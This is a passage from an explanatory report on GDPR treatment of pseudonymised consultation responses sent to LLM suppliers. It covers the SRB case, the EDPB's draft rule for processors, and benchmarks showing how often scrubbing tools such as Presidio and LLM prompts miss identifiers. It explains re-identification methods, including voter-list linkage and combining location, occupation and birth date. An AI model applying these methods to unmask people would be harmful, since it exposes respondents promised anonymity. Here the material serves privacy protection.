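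Coded data can also become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify the people concerned. The CJEU had held this for impersonal data in an earlier case about vehicle information, and in the SRB case it confirmed that the rule applies to coded data. If a contractor that could not identify anyone passed the coded bus responses to a newspaper in Port Carrow that could, the responses would be personal data for the newspaper and, indirectly, for the contractor.

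### Respondents must know who will receive their answers

The SRB argued that it did not have to mention Deloitte in its privacy statement. The law required it to list the recipients of personal data, and the SRB reasoned that Deloitte was not a recipient if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte.

The CJEU rejected this because the duty applies when an organisation collects the data, before any transfer. Its purpose is to let people decide whether to answer, and to help them defend their rights against recipients afterwards. The judges also noted that the SRB's procedure relied on consent, and that the validity of consent depends partly on whether people had this information first. The duty therefore depended on whether the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could do so later. Nobody disputed that the SRB could.

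A ministry that plans to use an LLM supplier should therefore name it, or at least the category of recipient, on the page where people type their answers. Coding or scrubbing the responses afterwards does not make up for leaving this out. A department that runs a consultation in March and buys a tool to analyse it in June could easily be caught out, because it would have to show that its March notice already covered such a supplier.

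### How the case ended

The CJEU rejected the SRB's claim that the comments were not personal data. It sent only the second argument, that the EDPS had infringed the SRB's right to good administration, back to the General Court, because that court had not examined the relevant facts.

The General Court never ruled on that argument either. According to LaCasse's article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*, the parties asked to withdraw the case and the court accepted this on 19 December 2025. Each side paid its own costs. The EDPS's finding of November 2020 therefore stands. Thomas Zerdick, an EDPS official, told LaCasse that the office treats the CJEU's judgment as fully valid and binding, and that the remaining dispute was only about procedure. Sebastian Kraska, a lawyer, suggested that the SRB had lost and may not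 have wanted to spend more on the case.

### The EDPB's rule for processors

Under the EDPB's July draft, whether an LLM supplier holds personal data when it receives only coded text can depend on the supplier's role. A processor must judge identifiability from its controller's position, while an organisation that decides for itself why and how to use the information judges it from its own.

The draft illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the extracts are personal data for the agency as well. In the second, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them and takes no instructions. Whether those extracts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself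 can identify the patients.

Suppose a transport ministry receives 20,000 responses about rural buses. It replaces the names with random codes, keeps the list linking codes to names on another system, and sends the coded text to a company whose LLM sorts it into themes. The ministry set the purpose and told the company what to produce, so the ministry is the controller and the company is its processor. The ministry can look up any code, so the responses are personal data for the ministry. Under the EDPB's rule, they are personal data for the company too, even if none of its employees can identify any of the writers.

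The company therefore has its own duties under the GDPR. It needs a contract with the ministry that meets Article 28, and it must keep the text secure, report any breach to the ministry, and follow the rules on sending personal data outside the EU.

If the ministry destroyed the list and the original responses, it would have to ask what it could still learn from the coded text. A response that only asked for later Sunday buses might then be anonymous for both organisations, but Margaret Ellery's would not be.

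The result also changes if the company uses the responses for a purpose of its own, such as improving its model. It then decides why and how to use them, so it would judge from its own position whether they are personal data. Oddly, this means the company might fall outside the GDPR for that use, although a contractor that only follows instructions is always subject to it. In practice the difference is small. The responses are still personal data for the ministry, which would need a legal basis for handing them over for that purpose and would have to tell respondents. The company would also need to be right that it could not identify anyone from the text.

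The EDPB bases its rule on the purpose of the GDPR, chiefly the need to stop controllers from escaping the regulation by outsourcing. It also argues that the duties the law places directly on processors must work alongside the contract.

### The case for judging the supplier separately

The EDPB's rule does not come from the SRB judgment. The EDPS told the CJEU that he did not need to fully assess what Deloitte could find out, because Deloitte was not a controller and was bound by contract to the SRB. The judges did not examine this argument, so one can still argue that a processor unable to identify anyone holds no personal data.

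Several passages of the judgment support this. The CJEU held that coding may prevent "persons other than the controller" from identifying someone, and a processor is such a person. It considered whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte itself and made no exception for contractors, although the EDPS had described Deloitte as one. It also reasoned that the law cannot impose duties such as informing people on an organisation that is in no position to identify them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the ruling as endorsing the relative approach, which judges data separately for each holder. That approach suggests asking whether the supplier itself can identify people.

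The point about impossible duties is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR makes the controller responsible for informing people. A processor has to keep data secure, follow instructions and report breaches to the controller, and it can do all of this without knowing whose data it is. One of the conditions the CJEU set for Deloitte also refers to processing under Deloitte's own control, which fits an independent firm better than a contractor following instructions. On balance the EDPB's reading seems stronger, but it is still a draft and the CJEU has not ruled on the question.

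The ministry has the same duties on both readings, so the dispute matters more to the respondents. If the text is not personal data for the supplier, only the contract, and not the GDPR, requires the supplier to secure it or report a leak. The EDPB similarly warned, when it intervened in the case, that organisations might share coded data, publish it or send it abroad without restriction.

The opposing reading is also hard to apply in practice. The supplier would have to know that none of the 20,000 responses identifies its writer, but it is paid to run software over the text, so probably nobody there has read them all. It is safer to treat the whole file as personal data whichever reading is right.

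### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments to EU digital law. Data would not necessarily be personal for an organisation just because somebody else could use it to identify a person. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when coded data stops being personal.

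The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should describe what personal data is rather than what it is not, and that the Commission should not decide what falls outside the law. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

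The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, deleted both changes from their first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Sweden and Poland, told the governments that deleting the changes was "not a good idea". In written comments from March 2026, collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed keeping the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue working on a new one.

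The government chairing the talks explained the deletion in June, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It accepted that a "subjective definition" could spare companies some obligations, but said that whether data was personal would then depend on each organisation's abilities and internal arrangements. That would make supervision much more complex and might weaken existing safeguards. It instead proposed a new Article 29a, which would leave the definition unchanged and add the main elements of the SRB ruling to the GDPR. The EDPB, rather than the Commission, would give an opinion on how to apply it.

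Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised this outcome from the other side. It argued that what was left of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals, which are not binding in the way articles are, and into guidance from the EDPB, whose powers would grow.

A compromise text of 3 September went further towards the Commission's idea by providing that coded data is not personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual, while leaving the general definition unchanged (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position, which keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise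 privacy concerns*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the reported German objections concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only then. Until they finish, the GDPR's definition stays as it is and the SRB judgment governs how to apply it to coded comments. The June version of Article 29a used the judgment's phrase "persons other than the controller". If that wording became law, an LLM supplier and a regulator could still disagree about whether it covers a processor.

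## How often name-removal tools miss identifiers

After the SRB ruling, coded comments can be anonymous for a recipient only if their wording identifies nobody. Deployers that try to remove identifying details mostly use scrubbing software, so the reliability of a promise such as "we remove all names before analysis" depends on how well the software works. Researchers have tested the common tools repeatedly, and none has found every identifier every time.

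### How the software finds identifiers

The simplest method is to search for patterns. A program can find email addresses, for example, by looking for a run of characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and an ending. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the other digits, so a program can also check whether a string of sixteen digits could be a real card number. Pattern searches are fast and give the same result every time, but they miss a phone number that someone types as "oh seven seven, double oh".

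Names follow no fixed pattern, so most tools find them with named-entity recognition (NER), software that labels stretches of text as names of things such as people, places and organisations. An NER model learns from text that people have labelled by hand, then gives each word a label that depends on the words around it. In "My name is Margaret Ellery", it should mark "Margaret" as the start of a person's name and "Ellery" as the rest of it. It can do this even if the surname wasn't in its training text, because "my name is" is a strong clue. "Ask Ellery about Tuesdays" contains much weaker clues.

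Many products combine the two methods. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) describes Presidio, a free Microsoft toolkit used by health care, finance and government organisations, as patterns plus an NER model from the software library spaCy. OpenAI made its Privacy Filter by converting a language model to label text instead of writing it. The filter sorts what it finds into eight categories, including people, email addresses and account numbers (Uppala, 2026, *OpenAI Privacy Filter*).

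An LLM needs only a written instruction to remove identifying details. With Anthropic's published prompt PII Purifier (PII means "personally identifiable information"), the model is instructed to replace these details with XXX and leave the rest of the text unchanged. With another prompt, Rescriber, the model receives a list of categories, from addresses to health information, and lists every item it finds so that ordinary software can delete them. An LLM can use the whole passage to work out whether "Hope" is a woman or a feeling, but it costs more to run and can give different answers to the same request.

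### What replaces the match

Once a tool has found a name, it has to delete or replace it. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) compares the options for German court rulings. Deleting the words makes a text hard to read and loses the most information. Numbered labels such as "city1" show when the same person or thing recurs.

Initials are common, and they can reveal who someone is. People in Port Carrow would recognise "M.E., midwife". Evert reports an experiment in which 54 law students tried to identify the people and organisations in 50 published rulings, with up to 35 minutes for each. Initials and complete omissions were about equally common in the passages the students could try to de-anonymise, but initials featured almost four times as often as omissions in the identifications that the researchers confirmed.

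The last option is a realistic substitute, so that Margaret Ellery might become Joan Pickard. Evert considers this safe for names and well suited to LLMs, because the text still reads naturally. Also, if the tool misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the invented ones. Substitution works less well for place names in a consultation, because if the software changed Port Carrow to another village, an official might plan a bus for the wrong place.

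### Counting the misses

Scrubbing tools can mask harmless words or miss names. Masking a harmless word loses some information, which the deployer can usually recover from the original. If a tool misses a name, whoever receives the text can read it, and the deployer may never find out. Testers therefore care more about recall than precision, but they need to report both because a tool could reach perfect recall by masking every word.

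A recall figure also depends on what the tester counts. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes recall per word from recall per item, where an item counts as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it. Suppose a letter opens "I am Margaret Ellery of Port Carrow" and ends "Yours, Margaret Ellery", and the tool masks everything except the signature. Its recall per word is 67 per cent, because it masked four of the six identifying words. Its recall per item is 50 per cent, because it protected the village but not the name. Its recall per document is zero, because the letter still contains her name.

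For an organisation using these tools, the risk per document matters most. Evert therefore measures risk as the share of texts with at least one missed identifier, assuming that any miss identifies the person. This assumption is pessimistic for first names, since "Margaret" in a comment about Sunday buses identifies hardly anyone, but it fits surnames and phone numbers reasonably well.

When submissions contain several identifiers each, the share of submissions with a miss can be much larger than the share of identifiers missed. Suppose that a tool finds 95 per cent of direct identifiers, that every submission contains three, and that misses are independent. The tool would find all three in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 per cent, of submissions. The other 14.3 per cent would still contain at least one identifier, which is about 7,100 submissions in a consultation that receives 50,000.

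Real errors are not independent. A respondent who spells her own name oddly may well type her phone number oddly too. The tool misses 7,500 of the 150,000 identifiers on average whether or not errors are independent, but those misses could fall in as many as 7,500 submissions if they never coincide, or as few as 2,500 if they bunch together as tightly as possible. The assumption of three identifiers each is also high for responses that average around 40 words. If only one response in ten had three identifiers and the rest had none, about 710 would keep at least one. Raising recall to 99 per cent would cut the original estimate of 7,100 submissions to about 1,500.

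The recall a tool needs depends on who will receive the text. Evert's team wants to publish up to 1.5 million German rulings a year without human editing, and regards recall above 99 per cent as essential. The team trained its models on rulings that six people had annotated or adjudicated, and found that each area of law and type of court needed its own training. The models found 98.9 per cent of identifying items in tenancy cases and 99.1 per cent in traffic cases. At the tenancy rate, if each ruling contained twenty identifying items and the errors were independent, about one ruling in five would keep at least one of them.

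d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, set a lower bar for the search data that Google must share with its rivals. They calculated that a tool for detecting names would need a recall of at least 88 per cent, and suggested 97.6 per cent to allow for errors in the data. They thought current methods could reach the first figure but would struggle with the second. They had no measurements of the tools Google uses, and they expected some identifiers to get through. Their lower figure relies on contracts and security controls that bind the recipients, which a deployer cannot impose on the readers of a published report. It also rests on an acceptable average risk, whereas the EDPB's draft requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the file.

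### RAT-Bench

Researchers used to test scrubbing tools mainly on hospital records and, from 2022, on the court cases in the Text Anonymization Benchmark. People marked the identifiers by hand, and a tool was scored on recall, the share of them it found. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, February 2026) objects that this treats all identifiers alike. A tool that removes every mention of gender but misses the dates of birth can have high recall and still leave most people easy to identify. *RAT-Bench* instead measures whether someone can still work out who the person is after a tool has scrubbed the text.

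The researchers started with a public sample of answers to a US census survey, which gave them realistic combinations of nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each test text, they drew five of the nine at random and chose a record whose five details would identify the right person in the US population with a probability above 90 per cent. They then added one invented direct identifier, which was a name, social security number, card number, phone number, email address or home address. For home addresses, they used the addresses of restaurants to avoid including anyone's real home.

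OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote a conversation that mentioned all these details, set in a doctor's surgery, an online meeting or a chat with an AI assistant. The researchers did this for 100 records at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the person states each detail plainly ("I am divorced"). At the hard level, the details appear in an unusual form, such as a phone number with an "euhm" in the middle. At the implicit level, the text contains no direct identifiers and only hints at the rest, for example by mentioning a train that runs in one part of California. Easy and hard texts were 750 to 1,000 words long, and implicit ones were about twice that.

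Twelve tools scrubbed the texts. Six used NER, five were LLMs with the PII Purifier or Rescriber prompt, and one, TEM, swapped words at random for similar ones. GPT-4.1, acting as the attacker, then read each scrubbed text and guessed the person's details. The researchers counted the person as re-identified if it guessed a direct identifier correctly. Otherwise, they used the indirect identifiers it had guessed correctly to calculate the chance of picking the right person out of the whole US population. They counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five, which roughly means that fewer than five people fit the description.

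The table gives the percentage of people whom the attacker re-identified. Lower is better.

| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Textwash | 39 | 55 | 32 |
| Scrubadub | 37 | 89 | 29 |
| UniNER | 41 | 81 | 37 |
| GliNER | 67 | 71 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1, PII Purifier prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
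| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PII Purifier prompt | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PII Purifier prompt | 37 | 72 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45 | 76 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36 | 63 | 25 |

TEM did worst, averaging 88 per cent across the easy and hard texts. With 100 texts per level, each figure could be off by up to ten points. UniNER's 37 per cent on the implicit texts is higher than the figure for no scrubbing, presumably by chance.

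Azure has the best average, but partly because it deleted harmless words. In one meeting transcript it masked the speaker label "Target" and most of the phrase "youth STEM program". It also masked "now", apparently as a time, even inside the word "know". A transport official would find such a text hard to use. GPT-4.1 with the PII Purifier prompt came second and altered the text far less.

On the easy texts, the tools usually caught the direct identifier, and the attacker succeeded mainly through the indirect ones. Tools often removed dates of birth, and some removed states and races, but for the other details they rarely stopped the attacker more than 20 per cent of the time. Most did not search for occupations or marital status. On the hard texts, many NER tools also missed direct identifiers, while LLMs still found most of them.

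Some of the misses look like simple errors. GliNER masked the name John Barker where he introduced himself but left it in the chatbot's reply. Scrubadub missed an email address written with "at" and "dot". Azure missed a name spelled out letter by letter, and GPT-4.1 missed a phone number written in words. People write identifiers in these ways in letters and web forms, especially when they suspect a form will reject an email address.

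The researchers also varied the number of identifiers in each text, which gives a rough check on the calculation above. When each text contained one easy direct identifier, TEM missed it 33 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed it only 1 per cent of the time. If TEM's errors were independent, it would leave at least one identifier in 86 per cent of texts containing five. The measured figure was 94 per cent.

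Failure rates depend heavily on what the tool is told to look for. In a trial on 50 of the texts, adding all fifteen types of identifier to the PII Purifier prompt cut GPT-4.1's failures from 30 to 14 per cent on easy texts and from 56 to 42 per cent on hard ones, but hardly changed them on the implicit ones. Adding only the direct identifiers did not help. A method that rewrites the text over several rounds had a failure rate of 2 per cent on easy texts when given the exact list of details to hide, but 56 per cent when given Presidio's general list. Consultation respondents choose which details to mention, so a deployer can never have the exact list.

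RAT-Bench is in some ways a harder test for name-removal tools than a typical consultation would be. The researchers deliberately chose people who are easy to single out and put six details about each into one conversation. A 40-word comment about Sunday buses contains far less personal detail. The scoring also gives the attacker credit for a correct guess, whether or not the attacker could know it was correct or find a list of people to match it against. Under the EDPB's draft, a technique counts only if the person using it can tell that it worked. However, a direct identifier such as an email address needs no further matching, and Margaret Ellery resembles the people in the benchmark quite closely.

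### Misspellings, shorthand and talk

Standard tests use well-edited text, but members of the public don't write that way. Zafar and Nowaczyk measured the difference with 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, which they made by putting invented personal details into templates. The messy examples included missing punctuation, chatty messages, abbreviations, spelling mistakes and mixtures of two languages. They tested Presidio, spaCy's NER model by itself, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small LLM that a public body could run on its own computers.

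Presidio's recall fell from 89 per cent on the tidy text to 78 per cent on the messy text, Qwen's from 92 to 79 per cent, and spaCy's from 85 to 71 per cent. If Presidio's 78 per cent applied to submissions with three identifiers each, more than half would still contain at least one.

Detection rates vary widely by type of identifier. Presidio found every social security number and internet address in both sets, because these follow a fixed format. In the messy text it found 95 per cent of people's names but only 46 per cent of locations. The gap may be partly due to the test, which used many invented place names, such as "Kellieborough", that could not have been in any model's training data. But a real village of 900 people probably appears in that data only rarely, and in a consultation on rural buses the village is often the detail that identifies the writer.

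Qwen handled spelling mistakes much better than spaCy, but it still missed 22 per cent of names in the messy text. It also gave 14 answers that the software could not read, so nothing in those texts was masked. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a match as correct even if it only overlapped the right words. A tool that masked "Margaret" and left "Ellery" would be scored as correct, so the true rates for scrubbing are somewhat worse.

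Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested how well tools find incomplete identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. In a sample of 1,000 invented records, Presidio found 23 per cent of complete identifiers and 2 per cent of partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78 per cent of the partial ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent. Presidio's figures are low partly because the benchmark has 51 types of identifier, including religion, trade union membership and allergies, and Presidio looks for far fewer by default. Presidio also scores very low on *PIIBench* (2026), another broad collection, though higher than the other ready-made tools compared there. These results are weak evidence of how well Presidio finds names, but they show that a deployer running it with default settings should not expect it to remove a respondent's religion or illness.

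Over-masking is a problem in text with many numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had 75 per cent recall but 25 per cent precision on maths tutoring messages, so three out of four things it masked were harmless. The best LLMs had similar recall and far better precision. Bus consultations are full of route numbers, times and dates, and a tool that over-masks numbers could well delete the "14" from complaints about the 14 bus.

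Interview transcripts are like long submissions because people describe their own lives at length in both. The Finnish Social Science Data Archive (FSD) tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant on two transcripts that researchers had already anonymised, after adding names, places, organisations and job titles for it to find. FSD's *AI for Verifying Text File Anonymisation* (2025) reports that the ordinary chat version missed the common first name Hannu and the towns of Lappeenranta, Kitee and Rovaniemi, and that rewording the instructions did not help much. The slower Researcher version found every name, including a place that the testers had left off their own checklist, but took more than an hour per file to mark them in the text.

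FSD then set up its own Copilot agent with detailed instructions, and the agent listed nearly all the identifiers in under a minute. Like Researcher, it never recognised the Finnish word for "head chef" as an occupation, and nobody could explain why. The lists also varied between runs, and sometimes the agent got stuck repeating one word. When FSD had Researcher anonymise a whole transcript, Researcher left in a detailed work history because each job was common by itself. A human editor would have seen that the combination might identify the person.

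FSD used Copilot only to check text that a researcher had already anonymised. As of autumn 2025, it could not use such tools on raw interviews because they contain personal data. A deployer that asks a cloud LLM to scrub submissions has the same problem, because the LLM must first receive the unscrubbed text. Van Staalduine and Zuiderwijk (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of ChatGPT for Personal Data Anonymization in Government*, studied this approach at the Dutch justice ministry and judged the risk of sending unscrubbed text to the public version of ChatGPT unacceptable.

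The same study shows how much one model's results can vary. It gave the older GPT-3.5 the same instruction three times for each text. On a passage from a Dutch translation of Jules Verne, the recall per word was 78, 83 and 90 per cent. On a story that ChatGPT had written around invented Dutch personal details, it averaged 99.6 per cent. A supplier might quote the 99.6 per cent figure, but it comes from text that the same model wrote.

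Running the model locally avoids sending raw text to an outside company. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 82 face-to-face interviews about game elements at work and 93 interviews conducted by an AI interviewer. The better of the two models tested, Microsoft's Phi, found over 91 per cent of the sensitive data, more than a human reviewer did. That is good news for deployers that now rely on officials to redact by hand, but it is still some way below the level that Evert's team demands. At 91 per cent, about a quarter of submissions with three identifiers would keep at least one, and a long interview with thirty would almost certainly do so.

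### Whose names the tools miss

Average recall also doesn't show whose identifiers remain. *Behind the Mask* (2022) argues that if software often misses a name held mostly by people of one ethnic group, members of that group face a higher privacy risk than others, even though everyone received the same promise of anonymity.

Suppose a tool finds 97 per cent of the names that are common in a country and 80 per cent of the names in a minority community that makes up a tenth of respondents. It finds about 95 per cent of names overall, but more than 40 per cent of the names it misses belong to that community. In a consultation on hate crime or asylum housing, these may be the people with most to lose from being recognised.

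Recent tests mostly compare languages, and the differences are large. Uppala ran the OpenAI Privacy Filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. On average the filter scored 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, which look much the same everywhere, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. In a test of names in general writing, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.25 in French, 0.07 in Portuguese and 0.05 in Italian. It was close to useless for Ukrainian (0.03) and Farsi (0.04). Most of the texts were not private messages, so a deployer would see higher scores, but nothing suggests that Ukrainian would rank any better in refugees' answers to a council survey.

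Presidio has a similar weakness. When Krčo and colleagues translated the task into Spanish and Chinese, using easy texts only, the attacker re-identified 88 per cent of people in Spanish and 86 per cent in Chinese after Presidio had scrubbed the text, compared with 48 per cent in English. Azure and GPT-4.1 each performed about the same in all three languages.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, rebuilt the benchmark for Malaysia with public bodies in mind. They used Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers, and tested Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia, the national language. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic LLM, scrubbed the text, the attacker's average success rate across easy and hard texts was 23 to 29 per cent, depending on the prompt and language. With the OpenAI Privacy Filter, it was 39 per cent in Malaysian English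 and 63 per cent in Bahasa Malaysia.

In Bahasa Malaysia, Presidio failed to protect 40 per cent of people even though it deleted most of the text. Chew and colleagues scored how closely each scrubbed text matched the original, where 1 means no change, and Presidio got 0.17. In Malaysian English it failed to protect 45 per cent, compared with an average of 59 per cent on the American texts. A different LLM wrote and attacked the Malaysian texts, so the two figures are not comparable and the study does not show whether Presidio does worse on regional English. None of the other tests comes closer to dialect, so it is unclear how the tools would handle a response in broad Scots.

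Vats and colleagues found that detectors were weak at separating the parts of a name. They also had trouble in their own benchmark with patronymics and double surnames, where it is less obvious which part is the family name. If a tool masks only one of a Spanish or Portuguese respondent's two surnames, the other remains in the text.

Deployers have some ways to narrow these gaps. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, combined patterns with an LLM for 13 locales whose languages have little training data. Their system's F1 score was 17 per cent higher than that of LLMs without the patterns, and 82 per cent higher than that of NER models trained for the task. Training on local examples also helps. Uppala found that a general multilingual model overtook the Privacy Filter after about 100 labelled examples of customer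 messages in French, German or Spanish. The comparison favours the trained model, which got credit for overlapping the right words while the filter had to match them exactly. Still, a department that runs a consultation every month could label a few hundred responses at little expense.

### How far this applies to consultation responses

None of these tests used responses to a public consultation. Most used invented text, partly for privacy reasons. Van Staalduine and Zuiderwijk worked inside a justice ministry but tested on text by Jules Verne because the ministry's documents were too confidential. The closest substitutes are the interviews, the maths tutoring messages and the artificial customer-support messages. Nearly all of these are longer or more specialised than a consultation response.

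The absolute percentages therefore do not carry over to citizen submissions. A respondent has usually given their name in a separate box and has little reason to repeat it, so open answers should contain fewer direct identifiers than RAT-Bench's conversations. Letters and emails, however, come with signatures, addresses and sometimes a forwarded thread containing other people's names. Short answers also give an NER model less context.

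Other findings should hold. Standard email addresses and phone numbers are easy to find, names are harder, and small places are harder still. No tool searches for occupations or illnesses unless someone configures it to. LLMs handle unusual wording and languages other than English better than NER tools, and they mask fewer harmless words. The LLMs in these tests are weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so a deployer that can afford a leading model would probably miss fewer identifiers than the tables show. Presidio and spaCy's models won't improve unless someone updates them.

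A deployer can replace these estimates with a measurement, because it already holds the real text. Two people mark the identifiers in a random sample of responses, the tool scrubs the same sample, and someone counts the identifiers it missed. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool catches at least 99 per cent of identifiers, the deployer needs a sample containing about 300 of them, with no misses. If only one response in ten contains an identifier, that means reading about 3,000 responses. To learn whether the tool protects respondents with Somali or Polish names equally well, the deployer would need a similar number of identifiers from each group.

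## Identification from location and other details left in the text

Even if a scrubbing tool removed every name, phone number and address, the remaining details could still describe only one person. Most facts about someone's life apply to many people, but a few together can apply only to the writer.

### How ordinary details combine

Suppose a town has 20,000 residents, and one of them tells the council that she is a teacher, uses a wheelchair and lives on the number 6 bus route. If 2 per cent of residents teach, 2 per cent use a wheelchair and 10 per cent live on the route, at least 400 people fit each detail. If the three traits are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit all of them is only 0.8.

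Since the person who wrote the submission fits the description, the expected number of 0.8 is roughly the number of other residents who would also fit it. The chance that there are no others is e^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. Someone who listed every resident who fits and picked one at random would be right about 69 per cent of the time, because the list would usually be very short. If the teacher also mentions something true of one resident in twenty, such as singing in a choir, the expected number of others falls to 0.04, and the chance that she is the only match rises to 96 per cent.

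Most of the narrowing comes from location. The same percentages give 24,000 teachers who use a wheelchair in a country of 60 million people, but only eight in the town. Knowing the bus route would narrow the group further.

The multiplication is only correct if the details are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another, but real details are often related. Many wheelchair users are past retirement age, so fewer of them teach. If only 0.5 per cent do, the expected number drops to 0.2, and the teacher is easier to identify than simple multiplication would make her seem. But if the council has built accessible flats along the route and 30 per cent of the town's wheelchair users live there, the number rises to 2.4 and she is harder to identify.

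An ordinary detail can also be rare in a particular place. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, gives the example of a Chicago postal district that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Fewer than twelve people under 65 lived there, so a 45-year-old resident would stand out. She concludes that nobody can predict which combinations are rare from how common each detail is by itself. Finding them requires counting the people who fit the whole combination.

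The words "the only midwife" narrow Margaret Ellery's submission to one person, so no multiplication is needed. Deleting "only" would not help, since anyone who knows the village knows it has one midwife. Suppose an editor changed "midwife" to "health worker", and 40 of the 900 villagers work in health or care. If 2 per cent of them use a wheelchair, the expected number of health workers who do is again 0.8, so she would be about as exposed as the teacher in the town. The mention of the ferry accident would expose her further.

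### Postcode, birth date and sex

Researchers first measured this effect in tables of data, not prose. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 US census that 87 per cent of Americans probably had a unique combination of ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63 per cent. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011), in *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, used health insurance records covering about a quarter of Montreal's population.

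| Population | Details known | Estimated share who are the only match |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1990 (Sweeney) | ZIP code, birth date, sex | 87% |
| US, 2000 (Golle) | ZIP code, birth date, sex | 63% |
| US, 1990 (Sweeney) | Town, birth date, sex | 53% |
| US, 1990 (Sweeney) | County, birth date, sex | 18% |
| Montreal (El Emam and colleagues) | Full postal code, birth date, sex | Almost 98% |
| Montreal (El Emam and colleagues) | First three characters of postal code, birth date | Close to 80% |
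| Montreal (El Emam and colleagues) | Full postal code, sex | Almost 0% |

Date of birth matters so much because it has so many possible values. Sweeney calculated that a hundred years of birth dates, two sexes and the five ZIP codes of Cambridge, Massachusetts, make 365,000 combinations, while the city had 54,805 voters. Few people give their date of birth in a comment about buses, but a story can identify them instead if it includes a detail such as surviving the 2019 ferry accident, which is rarer than having any particular birthday.

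Moving house also makes people easier to identify. In Montreal, hardly anyone had a unique postal code at a single time, but 17 per cent had a unique postal code history over two years, and 35 per cent over five. A respondent who writes "we moved here from Leith in 2021, and from Ayr before that" discloses the same kind of history.

Even if someone's details are unique, an attacker cannot identify them without a source that connects those details to a name. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It held each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex, and she used those details to find the medical records of William Weld, the state's governor. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, later calculated a 58 per cent chance that Weld was the only match and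 a 77 per cent chance that she had the right man. If the records had also mentioned his five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 per cent.

In a later test, researchers named far fewer people than were probably unique. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of 1,130 volunteers in a DNA research project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney and her team named 241 of them, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of those names were right, allowing for nicknames. In a village consultation, people who already know everyone would not need a voter list to identify who wrote a submission.

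### How location gets into a response

A consultation's title often reveals where most respondents live. If a council asks about one school, bus route or building site, masking place names in the answers does not hide the location. Masking helps only when the consultation covers a whole country or region.

Respondents narrow down their location within a known area when they explain how a proposal affects them. Someone who objects that new flats will block the afternoon sun from her kitchen must live in one of the few houses on the shaded side of the site. A parent who writes that closing the school would move a daughter in year 5 and a son in year 3 has described a family that others at the school can recognise. A patient who must reach the dialysis unit by seven, three mornings a week, is one of a small group the staff know by name. These details are the respondents' main arguments, so an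 official cannot remove them without weakening the response.

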